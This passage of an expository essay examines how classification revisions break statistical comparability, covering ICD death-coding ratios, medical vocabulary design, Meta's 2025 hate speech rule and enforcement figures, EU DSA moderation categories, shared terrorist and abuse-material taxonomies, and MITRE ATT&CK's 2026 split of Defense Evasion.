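The ratio reflects the mix of deaths in one year, and that mix changes. Deaths from presenile dementia rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, much faster than deaths from Alzheimer's itself. Anderson and colleagues estimated that double coding the 1998 deaths would have given a ratio of at least 1.69, and that the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. The published ratio of 1.55 was therefore already too low when the revision changed. For 1998, the difference between 1.55 and 1.69 amounts to roughly 3,000 deaths.

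A ratio of 1 can also occur when many deaths move into and out of a category. Kidney cancer had exactly 9,521 deaths under each revision, but not all of them were the same deaths. The ratio's published standard error would be zero if every death had stayed in the category, and its actual size implies that about 220 deaths left and another 220 entered.

An error in the coding software caused part of the fall in viral hepatitis, which had a ratio of 0.83, and the centre planned to fix it before the final figures for 1999. Other ratios depended on how coders read the rules. Under ICD-10, an accident counted as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate specified a "motor" vehicle, which produced a ratio of 0.85. US officials then decided that an accident on a road was enough, and the ratio rose to 0.98. Double coding helped find such problems before they affected years of statistics, but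 each fix made the existing ratio out of date.

The most tempting misuse of a ratio for totals is to apply it to smaller groups or single records. Suppose that two hospitals each recorded 100 pneumonia deaths under ICD-9. At the first, nearly all the patients had also had strokes, and only 20 of the deaths still count as pneumonia deaths under ICD-10. At the second, most patients had been healthy before, and 95 still count. Applying the national ratio of 0.70 gives 70 deaths for each hospital, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. The CDC, the statistics centre's parent agency, therefore warns that the ratios may not suit figures broken down by age, race or sex. Nor can the ratio show whether a particular patient's death was reclassified, so someone has to reread the certificate to find out.

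*The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* measured how often the two revisions agree, using 2,296,922 deaths coded under both. Depending on the cause, 26% to 100% of the deaths in a category under one revision were also in it under the other. In research on a dangerous workplace chemical, for example, if most deaths among exposed workers were coded under one revision and most deaths among unexposed workers under the other, the change of coding could make the chemical look more or less harmful than it is.

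Researchers who need more than a ratio can use the double-coded records. Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* describes the nearly complete version of the file, in which all but 0.9% of the 2,318,212 records from 1996 have both codes. The rest lack ICD-10 codes, partly because the original input files for some deaths were lost, and coders can't apply new rules to a case when only its old code survives.

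WHO publishes crosswalks between ICD-10 and ICD-11 for comparing data, but advises against using them to generate ICD-11 codes automatically from ICD-10 codes.

### Identifiers that never change their meaning

Double coding measures a break in the figures after someone has decided to make it, but some breaks can be avoided. In 1998 James Cimino, a medical informatics researcher at Columbia University, set out how to avoid them in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, which lists twelve requirements for the vocabularies that computers use to store medical information. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* describes these requirements as having become foundational.

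The most important requirement for old records is "concept permanence", which means that the meaning of a concept's identifier must never change. Editors may give the concept a better name or mark it as inactive. For example, when a new type of pacemaker came into use, editors could safely rename the old entry from "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" because it still referred to the same devices.

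Before doctors could test for hepatitis C, they diagnosed "non-A-non-B hepatitis" in patients who seemed to have neither of the known types. Many of these patients did have hepatitis C, but renaming the old entry "hepatitis C" would give every patient with the earlier diagnosis a new one that no doctor had made. Deleting the entry would leave the old records referring to nothing. Cimino's solution is to keep the entry but stop using it for new patients.

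He also wanted identifiers to be free of meaning. Dewey numbers show a subject's place in the scheme, so they change when the subject moves. Decimal codes can also run out of room, because each level has space for only ten entries. ICD-11 has identifiers with and without meaning. In the Foundation, the entry for tumours has the number 1630407678, which is unrelated to its place in the scheme. In the main list, type 1 diabetes has the code 5A10, where the 5 stands for the chapter.

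Two more of the requirements concern how a vocabulary grows. Editors should publish a clear account of each change and the reason for it, and should never reuse a code. They should also expect to have two ways of recording the same thing. A doctor might record "pneumonia" and add "left lower lobe", and a few years later the vocabulary might gain a single entry for "left lower lobe pneumonia". A search for the new entry alone would miss the earlier patients. If the new entry has a formal definition that links it to the two older concepts, a computer can find both groups.

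SNOMED CT, a very detailed vocabulary for patient records, follows these principles closely. Its owner, SNOMED International, never changes what a code means. When new medical knowledge makes a code outdated, the organization inactivates it and may supply a more precise replacement.

Permanence would not have prevented the drop in recorded pneumonia deaths. The meaning of "pneumonia" stayed the same, but a rule about which condition to count lowered the figures. The Alzheimer's case is closer to what Cimino had in mind, but even there the code changed, from 331.0 to G30. The name stayed the same, and most people who read a table of deaths look only at the name. Permanent identifiers protect individual records, but published totals also need a note of the rules used to produce them.

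### "Not elsewhere classified"

Most classifications have residual categories for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. In medicine, their names often include the words "not elsewhere classified". Cimino wanted to ban them because they have no definition except what the other categories leave out, so their content changes whenever an editor adds a category somewhere else. He called this "semantic drift". Records from 1990 and 2000 can therefore have the same residual code but almost nothing in common.

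In the American double coding, "all other diseases" lost about 12,000 deaths, a tenth of its total, although the certificates were identical. One reason is that ICD-10 moved end-stage kidney disease from this group to kidney failure. Presenile dementia, which supplied most of the deaths newly counted as Alzheimer's, also had no line of its own in the summary list. A small residual category can change proportionally far more. "Other nutritional deficiencies" rose from 98 deaths to 608, a ratio of 6.2.

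SNOMED International bars new "not elsewhere classified" codes from its vocabulary. This is practical for patient records, where a doctor who can't find the exact disease can choose a broader concept. It is much harder for a statistical list, which must have a place for every death. ICD-11 still has two kinds of residual category. "Unspecified" is for records that lack detail, and Cimino didn't object to it. His objection does apply to "other", which is for detailed records that match no category on the list.

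An "other" category that keeps growing suggests that a named category is missing. But comparing its size over time makes sense only between releases with the same named categories. Every "other" code should therefore be recorded with its release number, even if the remaining codes don't need one.

### COVID-19

In their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe the history of the ICD as a long series of compromises between statisticians, doctors, insurers and others who want different things from it. They argue that every category favours somebody's point of view. New diagnoses tend to expose these differences.

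The most urgent recent case was COVID-19, which appeared after WHO had stopped maintaining ICD-10 but before ICD-11 took effect. ICD-10 had a block of spare codes for emergencies, and in early 2020 WHO assigned two of them, U07.1 for cases in which a test had identified the virus and U07.2 for cases that doctors had diagnosed without a positive test.

The argument for separate codes for confirmed (U07.1) and suspected (U07.2) COVID-19 is that many places had too few tests. If only confirmed cases had a code, a country's death toll would have depended heavily on how many tests it could do. A single code for all cases would have made it impossible to separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. But the second code works only if the records include test results, and American death certificates usually don't. The US statistics centre therefore chose not to use U07.2 for deaths, and its coders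 gave "probable COVID-19" the same code as a confirmed case. As a result, U07.1 deaths in the United States include probable cases and aren't comparable with those in a country that used both codes. In a future pandemic, WHO would issue emergency codes in both ICD-10 and ICD-11.

### Gaming disorder

People disagreed about whether gaming disorder, which is new in ICD-11, should be a category at all. It describes a pattern of video gaming that the person can't control, that takes priority over other parts of life, and that continues despite the harm it does. Healio's *WHO announces ICD-11 now in effect* (2022) notes that doctors should normally diagnose it only if the symptoms have lasted at least a year, though this period may be shorter in severe cases.

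Supporters argued that clinics were already treating such patients, and that a shared definition would help with research and paying for care. Opponents thought the evidence was too weak. They argued that heavy gaming is often a way of coping with depression or anxiety, and that a formal diagnosis would stigmatize many people who simply play a lot. The one-year rule addresses part of this objection, since it excludes someone who spends a summer on a new game, but it doesn't show whether the gaming is a disorder or a symptom of one. The number of diagnoses can't show this either, because it starts at zero when the code is introduced and will rise as doctors learn about the code.

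### Sexuality and gender

ICD-9 listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. WHO dropped it from ICD-10, which the World Health Assembly endorsed in 1990, but kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their sexual orientation. ICD-11 removed that diagnosis too. Supporters of the removal argued that the distress usually came from other people's hostility, and that the diagnosis helped justify attempts to "cure" gay people. Opponents replied that some patients asked for help and doctors needed a way to record why, though doctors can record depression or anxiety in a gay patient with the same code they use for anyone else.

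Transgender people presented WHO with a different problem, because many need medical treatment, and insurers and health services rarely pay for treatment without a diagnosis. ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" as a mental disorder. ICD-11 replaced it with "gender incongruence" in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health, to reduce stigma while preserving access to care. Some campaigners objected that any diagnosis still treats being transgender as an illness. They objected most strongly to the separate category for children, who receive no hormones or surgery before puberty. The American Psychiatric Association has kept gender dysphoria in its manual of mental disorders, on the grounds that treatment is for the distress. The same patient can therefore have a mental disorder under the American manual but not under ICD-11.

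Moving a category out of the mental disorders chapter lowers the total for mental disorders without any change in the patients, and a statistician can correct for this by adding the category back. When a category is removed from the classification altogether, the new figures contain no count to add back. The ICD-9 code for homosexuality, 302.0, has no counterpart in ICD-11, so its row in a crosswalk would be empty. But the code is still in old hospital records, and anyone counting how many people received the diagnosis has to be able to look up what it meant.

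## How do online platforms redraw categories that people dispute and adapt to?

Online platforms revise their categories much more often than librarians or medical coders do. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists 25 dated versions of its hate speech rule between May 2018 and February 2024. Platforms also face two problems that Dewey's editors seldom do: people can read the rules and reword their posts in response, and many of them never accepted the category boundaries.

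### From a public rule to an automated classifier

The Independent reported that Meta's public rules summarise far more detailed, usually secret rules that its moderators apply. Reviewers label posts according to these internal rules, and engineers train classifiers on the labels.

When a platform changes its public rule, its staff, training labels and classifiers catch up at different speeds. Meta published a new hate speech rule on Tuesday 7 January 2025. According to Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*, employees and contractors began to learn two days later what it would mean in practice. Old training labels take longer to fix because someone has to reread the posts, and a classifier keeps applying the old boundary until engineers retrain or adjust it. Meta has also begun testing language models trained on the text of its rules, but only experiments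 can show whether such a model's decisions change when the text is edited.

A platform's public rules and internal guidance can disagree even before a revision. The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, describes one such case in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). Meta's public rule used to prohibit calls to exclude people because of their sex or gender identity, with an exception only for health and support groups. Unpublished guidance also let reviewers leave up calls for exclusion from sports, and let specialist teams leave up calls for exclusion from bathrooms. In January 2025 Meta published both exceptions and let all reviewers apply the one for bathrooms. The treatment of calls for exclusion from sports stayed the same, although anyone who compared only the old and new public rules would have expected fewer removals.

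Meta applies its current rules to everything on the platform, regardless of when it was posted. An old post can therefore become acceptable when the rules change, but the company's counts of past removals still reflect the earlier rules.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta renamed its rule from "Hate Speech" to "Hateful Conduct" but kept the core definition: a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or gender identity. It mostly changed the list of what counts as an attack. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* shows the deleted and added words together, so readers can trace each edit.

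The company deleted its bans on saying that a protected group doesn't or shouldn't exist, on comparing women to household objects, on blaming groups for the coronavirus, and on general expressions of hatred such as "I hate". New exceptions let users allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, and argue for gender-based limits on military, police and teaching jobs. The company still prohibited slurs, Blackface and Holocaust denial, Fortune (2025) reported.

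In one edit, Meta moved the ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment from its list of dehumanising comparisons to harmful stereotypes, a relocation like those in Dewey. A reader who looked only at the deleted words would have thought Meta now allowed the comparison.

Meta also changed its enforcement at the same time. According to *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. The definition, the detectors and the thresholds all changed within a few months, so any later change in the figures could come from any of them.

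### The arguments for and against

Meta argued that immigration and gender are subjects of ordinary political debate, and that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. It also admitted that its systems made many mistakes, estimating that one or two in every ten of the millions of items it removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed wrongly. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, welcomed the changes. EFF, a digital rights group, was also encouraged at first, and pointed to reports that LGBTQ content had been heavily censored through moderation errors.

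EFF objected that Meta's new rule applied its free speech standard selectively. The text supports this objection, since it allows users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation but not because of their religion, although people also argue about religion on television and in Congress. Platformer described the changes as partly an attempt to bring Meta's speech policies closer to the incoming Trump administration.

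Meta's arguments about error rates and free speech need different evidence. The high error rate is a good reason to change detectors and thresholds, but it doesn't help decide where the boundary should be, because removing a post that the old rule clearly prohibited was not an error. The free speech argument would apply even if the classifier were perfect, and so would the objection that some newly permitted posts harm the people they describe.

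In April 2025 a majority of the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two videos criticising the presence of transgender people in a women's bathroom and a girls' race, reasoning that platforms need strong grounds to suppress speech on a matter of public debate. But in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had first reviewed their effects on human rights. The Board asked for such a review, with progress reports every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rule, arguing that rules should be neutral.

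Meta replied in June 2025, in an update to its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024). It said it had assessed the risks beforehand and considered other safeguards, such as user reports. The reply doesn't include the assessment, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Meta promised only to study the feasibility of the Board's requests, and it argued that a clear rule sometimes has to contain words that offend some people. The rule still contained "transgenderism" in November 2026.

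### What the enforcement figures can show

Meta's removals fell by up to 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, which counted 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025. Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of that quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

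A platform can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate if it removes fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and later removes 500, 75 of them wrongly. The number of mistakes has halved, but precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 85% both times. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, which looks better than the 80% to 90% implied by the estimate for December 2024. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate left out large spam attacks. Precision also doesn't measure how many violating posts the system missed.

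Meta uses prevalence to track missed posts. Prevalence is the percentage of content views in which people saw something that broke the rules. In early 2025, it stayed about the same in most categories but rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta attributed this rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

Prevalence depends on the current rule, so it is unsuitable for judging a change to that rule. Suppose that 200 of every million views are of posts that break the old rule, and that the new rule permits the posts behind 80 of those views. Prevalence falls from 0.020% to 0.012%, although users see the same posts. If views of the newly permitted posts then triple to 240, prevalence stays at 0.012%, but measured by the old rule it would have risen to 0.036%.

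This matters for a dispute that The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported in June. The campaign group CCDH had found that racist and gendered abuse jumped after the changes, and Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both could be right, because some of the abuse may no longer count as hateful conduct. CCDH also found more comments inciting violence against President Trump, but these come under a separate rule, so Meta's figure doesn't cover them. In a survey by the advocacy group GLAAD, which doesn't depend on Meta's definition, 72% of respondents reported seeing more hate against protected groups. However, the survey measures what respondents noticed after a much-publicised change, and they may have been looking harder for hate.

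Meta could separate the effects by double coding a random sample of views under the old and new rules.

Reviewers can change how they apply a rule even when the rule stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase", from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because better-trained reviewers labelled the samples differently. The same report announced that Meta would start using AI to measure prevalence. In the next report, nudity on Facebook fell by about a third, and Meta credited language models that caught more of it. Outsiders can't tell whether the new measurement method also contributed to the drop.

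### The European Union's common categories

Platforms have their own rules, so their moderation figures are hard to compare. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database, and to publish summary reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribed common templates for the reports from 1 July 2025, and the European Commission changed the database's categories to match on the same day.

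The official documentation, the European Commission's *API and Schema*, lists 16 main categories, up from 14, with more specific keywords beneath them. It includes a crosswalk from the old labels to the new ones. These are some of the changes:

| Level | Old label | New label | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Unsafe and/or illegal products | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products | Reworded, with a new identifier |
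| Category | Scope of platform service | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Replaced by a residual category |
| Category | Pornography or sexualized content | None | Removed |
| Category | None | Cyber violence | Added |
| Keyword | Misinformation; disinformation; foreign information manipulation and interference | One keyword naming all of them | Merged |
| Keyword | Hate speech | Hate speech, now limited to illegal incitement against protected groups | Narrower wording, same identifier |

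The last row breaks Cimino's rule that an identifier should never change its meaning. A researcher who searches for the hate speech keyword across 2025 will get decisions made under a broad label through June and a narrower one from July. The Commission has at least left the older statements unchanged, so anyone who checks the date can tell which definition applied. But its crosswalk contains no counts, so it can't show how many decisions moved between categories.

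Moderation volumes are harder to compare across platforms than the European Commission suggested in March 2026, when its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) said people could now do so easily. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' first harmonised reports with the 630 million statements the same platforms had sent to the DSA Transparency Database for the second half of 2025. The two sources should agree on how many times a platform acted on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. Instagram's figures were close, with 53 million actions in the database and 56 million in its report. LinkedIn had 150,000 in the database and four million in its report. Excluding advertisements, YouTube had 170,000 in the database and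 30 million in its report.

Some of the mismatches arise because platforms interpret the same form differently. When a post breaks both the law and a platform's own terms, LinkedIn and Pinterest file it under their terms. Only Snapchat systematically used the field for marking such posts as illegal too. X sends the database only its decisions about illegal content, though its report lists 21 million actions under its terms.

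The accuracy figures are just as hard to compare. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, while Facebook reported 52%. YouTube's systems are very unlikely to miss nearly every violating video, so the companies probably calculated recall over different sets of posts. Recall figures are of little use for comparing platforms unless they are calculated on a common reference set.

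Each platform uses the European labels but still has its own rules. If Meta stops removing a kind of insult, the count it reports under "Illegal or harmful speech" can fall even though the European category has not changed.

### Shared lists of terrorist content

Some platforms also share the results of their classification. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of hashes, which are numbers computed from files and used to identify them. When one company adds the hash of a terrorist video, the others can look for matches on their own services. Each member decides what to do about a match, but they all need to agree on what belongs in the database.

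At first, platforms relied on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list to define who was a terrorist. The database accepted only material produced by groups and people on that list, which spared companies from deciding for themselves. But the list was too narrow, because it left out attackers who belonged to no listed group. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published an argument that the list could bias the database even if the list itself was unbiased, because it includes only groups whose acts are severe enough for international sanctions.

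GIFCT widened the taxonomy in steps. In 2019 it added recordings that attackers make of their own violence. GIFCT (2021) then collected rival proposals from experts, including one that placed extremism on a continuum and another designed for violence with no organisation behind it. After that report, GIFCT added attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist material. In the GIFCT (2022) taxonomy, material can qualify through the UN list, through a declared incident or on behavioural grounds. The behavioural route requires at least that the producer is not a government body and that the material has a recognisable sign of violent extremism.

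All these steps expanded the taxonomy, so the existing hashes stayed valid. Narrowing it would take more work. If the United Nations removed a group from its list, members would have to find the hashes that had qualified only because of the listing. The labels would help, since they can name the group and describe the behaviour.

### One set of labels for many laws

INHOPE, an association of hotlines that take reports of child sexual abuse material, has a harder version of the problem because its hotlines must follow national law, and countries define illegal material differently. GIFCT's members, by contrast, can differ in their policies. If a hotline labels a file only as "illegal", a hotline in another country can infer very little about whether the file is illegal there.

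INHOPE's solution is to separate describing a file from deciding whether it is illegal. Analysts use its Universal Classification Schema to label what a file contains. The next step, described in INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema*, is to translate each country's law into combinations of labels so that software can work out where the file is illegal.

Suppose analysts label files using three labels, A, B and C. One country prohibits files labelled both A and B, while another prohibits files labelled A and either B or C. A file labelled A and C is then legal in the first country and illegal in the second. If the first country adopts the second's law, the software applies the new rule to every labelled file without an analyst having to look at the material again. ICD-11 separates its store of concepts from its statistical lists for a similar reason.

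The method works only if the labels record the features that the new law depends on. INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema*, from June 2025, announced refined labels and clearer definitions. INHOPE expects further revisions as technology and legislation change. When a new version adds a label, the label's absence from an older record can mean either that the file lacks the feature or that nobody checked for it. Each record therefore needs to include the version number of the scheme used to label it.

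AI developers could label cyber requests in the same way. If reviewers had recorded whether each request concerned source code or a compiled program, the developer could have made the change that NeuralTrust described for Claude Opus 5 by writing a new rule for combining labels, without rereading the stored examples. It would still have had to retrain any detector trained on the old verdicts.

### People respond to their classification

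The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in the 1990s that classifying people differs from classifying things because people can learn how they are classified. They may then change how they behave or think of themselves, until the original description no longer fits and experts have to revise it. He called this the "looping effect". One of his examples was multiple personality, a diagnosis that shaped how patients understood and described their symptoms, which then changed what doctors expected to see.

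Looping can happen in good faith. Some people adopt a slur for their own group and use it with pride, which gives the word two uses that a simple list can't distinguish. Meta's rule allows such use when the intention is clear, yet the Oversight Board found that the company had wrongly removed a drag artist's video that used a slur this way. Others deliberately change their wording to avoid a rule. In both cases, a classifier trained on last year's posts becomes less accurate even though the category definition stays the same.

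Meta keeps its definition of a slur separate from its lists of slurs for each region. *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024) describes an annual audit of the lists and extra audits around elections and crises. Staff study how people use each word and consider how much legitimate speech a ban would remove. Meta can therefore add or remove a word without changing the definition. Each revised list still changes which posts the system removes, so it needs its own date.

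AI developers should expect similar responses when they publish definitions. Professionals can see from Anthropic's cyber categories what the company considers high-risk, and even honest users may phrase their requests differently after reading them.

### Categories without an agreed boundary

Clearer wording removes some disagreements about a category, but others remain. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People agree that these words name something valuable and complex, but they weigh its parts differently, and each side can give good reasons for its own use. They can't settle the dispute with a dictionary because they disagree about what deserves the name. Critics of Gallie reply that some of these disputes are about vague words, or about two different ideas that share a word, and that a better definition would help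 with those.

Hate speech fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept fairly well, except that people who use the term are arguing about what to condemn. Oversight Board members read the same rules and watched the same two videos but disagreed about whether they broke the pre-2025 rules. A minority concluded that both did, while the majority found that neither did. The minority understood the posts as attacks on transgender people's place in society, and the majority saw them as contributions to a public debate.

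A numerical boundary doesn't necessarily settle disputes about a category. Meta prohibits its most severe class of attacks only when they target more than half of a group, and if the wording is unclear it assumes that they target fewer. The Oversight Board considered a German post saying that the country needed no more "gang-rape specialists". A majority read it as a generalisation about immigrants, while a minority found that it did not state or imply that all or most immigrants were rapists. The Board recommended reversing Meta's assumption, so that an attack would break the rule unless it clearly referred to less than half of the group. Meta refused because it thought the change would remove legitimate speech. Meta and the Board disagreed about whether to risk removing legitimate speech or leaving attacks up, and counting more posts would not have resolved that disagreement.

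A company can still settle a contested boundary for its own purposes and train its reviewers to apply it consistently. High agreement among them shows that they have learned the company's rule, but people outside the company may reject it. When reviewers disagree and the reference set keeps only the majority label, a later editor can't tell a careless mistake from a real dispute. If the set keeps each reviewer's label and the reason for it, the editor can find the disputed cases and relabel those first when the boundary changes.

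## How have lists of cyber threats and AI harms been revised?

Security teams labeled their detectors by category long before AI developers did. A typical detection rule monitors a company's computers and raises an alert when, for example, somebody stops the antivirus program. The engineer who writes the rule tags it with a category, and managers use the tags to see which kinds of attack the company can detect.

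Many teams take their tags from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its broadest categories, called tactics, are attackers' goals, such as stealing passwords. Each tactic contains techniques for reaching that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques. Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques all have identifiers that look permanent, such as TA0006 for a tactic or T1564 for a technique. ATT&CK has separate sections for company networks ("Enterprise"), mobile phones and industrial control systems.

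MITRE's *Version History* shows a new release of ATT&CK every April and October since 2021. Tools built on ATT&CK are "typically tethered to the version" that was current when they were built, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025).

### How MITRE records a change

The catalogue has a version number, and so does every entry in it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for April, define the things that can happen to an entry:

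| Operation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major version change | The entry goes from, say, 1.0 to 2.0 | Delay Execution, when MITRE moved it to a different tactic |
| Minor version change | The entry goes from, say, 1.0 to 1.1 | Command Execution, from 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Patch | MITRE corrects a typo, link or other detail and keeps the number | Service Metadata, still 2.0 |
| Revocation | A different entry replaces this one | Default Credentials, now a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials |
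| Deprecation | The entry goes out of use and nothing replaces it | Deliver Malicious App via Authorized App Store |
| Deletion | The entry disappears from the data | None in the April or October 2026 release notes |

The distinction between revocation and deprecation is the most useful part of this scheme. Software that finds a revoked identifier can follow a pointer to its successor, but a deprecated identifier has no successor, so a person has to decide what to do with the rules that use it. MITRE keeps a deprecated entry's page online with a warning, so old reports that cite it still make sense.

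The version numbers are less informative. The release notes define a major change only by how the version number changes, not by which edits qualify. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), a technique created on 14 April, was last modified on 11 September but is still at version 1.0. By MITRE's definitions that edit was a patch, but anyone who wants the exact wording a colleague used in May needs the date as well as the version number.

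Each release comes with two change logs. One shows the old text beside the new for people to read. The other is a JSON file that programs can read, so a company can automatically list its own rules that use a changed entry. MITRE's *diffStix* tool produces the same kind of comparison for two versions that the user chooses. Dewey's equivalence tables served the same purpose for librarians, who had to look up each number by hand.

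### The end of "Defense Evasion"

Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, removed Defense Evasion, one of its oldest tactics. The tactic had covered everything attackers do to avoid detection. The definition that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reproduces gives disabling security software and encrypting data as examples. Disabling defences and hiding from them are quite different problems for a defender, so MITRE split the tactic accordingly.

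The first half is Stealth, in which attackers make their activity look normal. MITRE limits it to techniques that work "without modifying security controls" and leave defensive systems intact. The second half, Defense Impairment, covers the techniques that Stealth excludes, which MITRE describes as direct interference with defensive systems.

D3 Security, a security software vendor, explains in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) why the difference between hiding and breaking a defence matters in practice. When an alert is about hiding, the security team should investigate whether anything is wrong. When an attacker has broken a defence, the team should isolate the affected machine at once and check whether its controls still work.

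MITRE gave users plenty of warning. It presented the plan at its conference in October 2025, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reported at the time. MITRE was then still calling the second tactic "Impair Defenses". It published its reasons in March 2026, and the release included a crosswalk.

MITRE took a risk by reusing an identifier. Its table of tactics gives Defense Impairment a new identifier, TA0112, but gives Stealth TA0005, which used to mean Defense Evasion. The TA0005 label on old records is therefore still valid, but it now has a narrower meaning. The reuse breaks Cimino's rule on identifiers, and MITRE made the change at once, without the waiting period that Dewey's editors usually allow.

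Techniques fared better than tactics, as these examples show:

| Before version 19 | From version 19 | What a search for the old identifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| TA0005 Defense Evasion | TA0005 Stealth and TA0112 Defense Impairment | Old alerts of both kinds, but new alerts only for Stealth |
| T1562 Impair Defenses, with T1562.001 Disable or Modify Tools and T1562.006 Indicator Blocking | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools | Old alerts only |
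| T1562.004, on system firewalls | T1686 Disable or Modify System Firewall | Old alerts only |
| T1211 Exploitation for Defense Evasion | T1211 Exploitation for Stealth and T1687 Exploitation for Defense Impairment | Old alerts of both kinds, but new alerts only for Stealth |
| T1564 Hide Artifacts | T1564 Hide Artifacts, now under Stealth | Everything |

In the second row, the reverse happened: "Disable or Modify Tools" kept its name but got a new identifier, because it now also covers its former parent and a neighbouring sub-technique. This is the safer way to widen a category, because a search for the old identifier, T1562.001, stops finding new alerts and someone eventually notices. A search for TA0005 still returns results every day, so the change in what it covers is easy to miss.

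As with Dewey's merged numbers for rock music, the conversion works in only one direction, because three old identifiers now lead to T1685.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists 17 revoked Enterprise techniques, each with its successor. MITRE changed the tactic in all 17 revoked records from "defense-evasion" to "stealth", although 15 of the successors are in Defense Impairment. A program that reads the tactic from a revoked record will therefore file "Impair Defenses" under Stealth, whose definition excludes it, unless it first follows the pointer to the successor.

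MITRE could have retired TA0005 when it split the tactic and given both halves new identifiers. It has retired tactics before without reusing their identifiers. For example, the content of *Priority Definition Direction* moved to the Enterprise section, but the tactic's page still has its old text under a deprecation warning. Keeping TA0005 for Stealth saves some work because rules about hiding need no new tag, but analysts will spend much more time working out why their charts changed in April 2026.

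### What users had to remap

A company that used only its vendor's ready-made rules had little to do. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of one widely used security product, says that Elastic updates the tags on those rules. Customers must update the tags on rules they wrote themselves. The guide tells them to start with T1562 and its sub-techniques, which have definite successors. For every other rule still tagged Defense Evasion, they must decide whether the behaviour it detects hides the attacker's activity or breaks defences. A few techniques moved instead to other tactics, such as Execution or Privilege Escalation.

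A crosswalk can't update every tag. For example, a rule tagged T1211, which covers attackers who exploit software flaws to get past defences, might now belong under the renamed T1211 or the new T1687. D3 Security advises deciding rule by rule according to what the attacker was trying to achieve, and the old tag doesn't record that.

Past alerts are harder to fix than rules. In Elastic's software, each alert stores its own copy of the rule's tags, so retagging a rule affects only new alerts. A search for TA0005 then returns both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts. Each alert also stores the tactic's name, so an analyst can still separate the two groups by filtering on both the ID and the name.

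In an invented example, a company gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month. In 65 of them the attacker was hiding, in 25 the attacker disabled something, and ten involve techniques that are now in both tactics, which D3 Security reports MITRE allows. After retagging, the same activity produces 75 alerts under TA0005 and 35 under TA0112. A chart of TA0005 shows a 25% drop, even though, as D3 Security puts it, "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28". Adding the two tactics together gives 110 because ten alerts are counted twice, so the analyst has to count each alert once to get back to 100.

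None of this work changed the detectors themselves. A conventional rule stores its tag separately from the query an engineer wrote, so it catches the same events after the tag changes. An AI developer who split a category in the same way would have more work to do, because a probe trained on examples of "defence evasion" produces one score for both kinds. Editing a tag wouldn't make the probe distinguish them, so the developer would have to relabel the examples and train two probes.

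Coverage percentages also stop being comparable when the catalogue is restructured. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) describes the largest rebuild so far, which introduced sub-techniques and turned 266 Enterprise techniques into 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. A team that had rules for 133 of the old techniques could say it covered half the catalogue. After the rebuild, the percentage covered by the same rules depended on whether the team counted techniques, sub-techniques or both.

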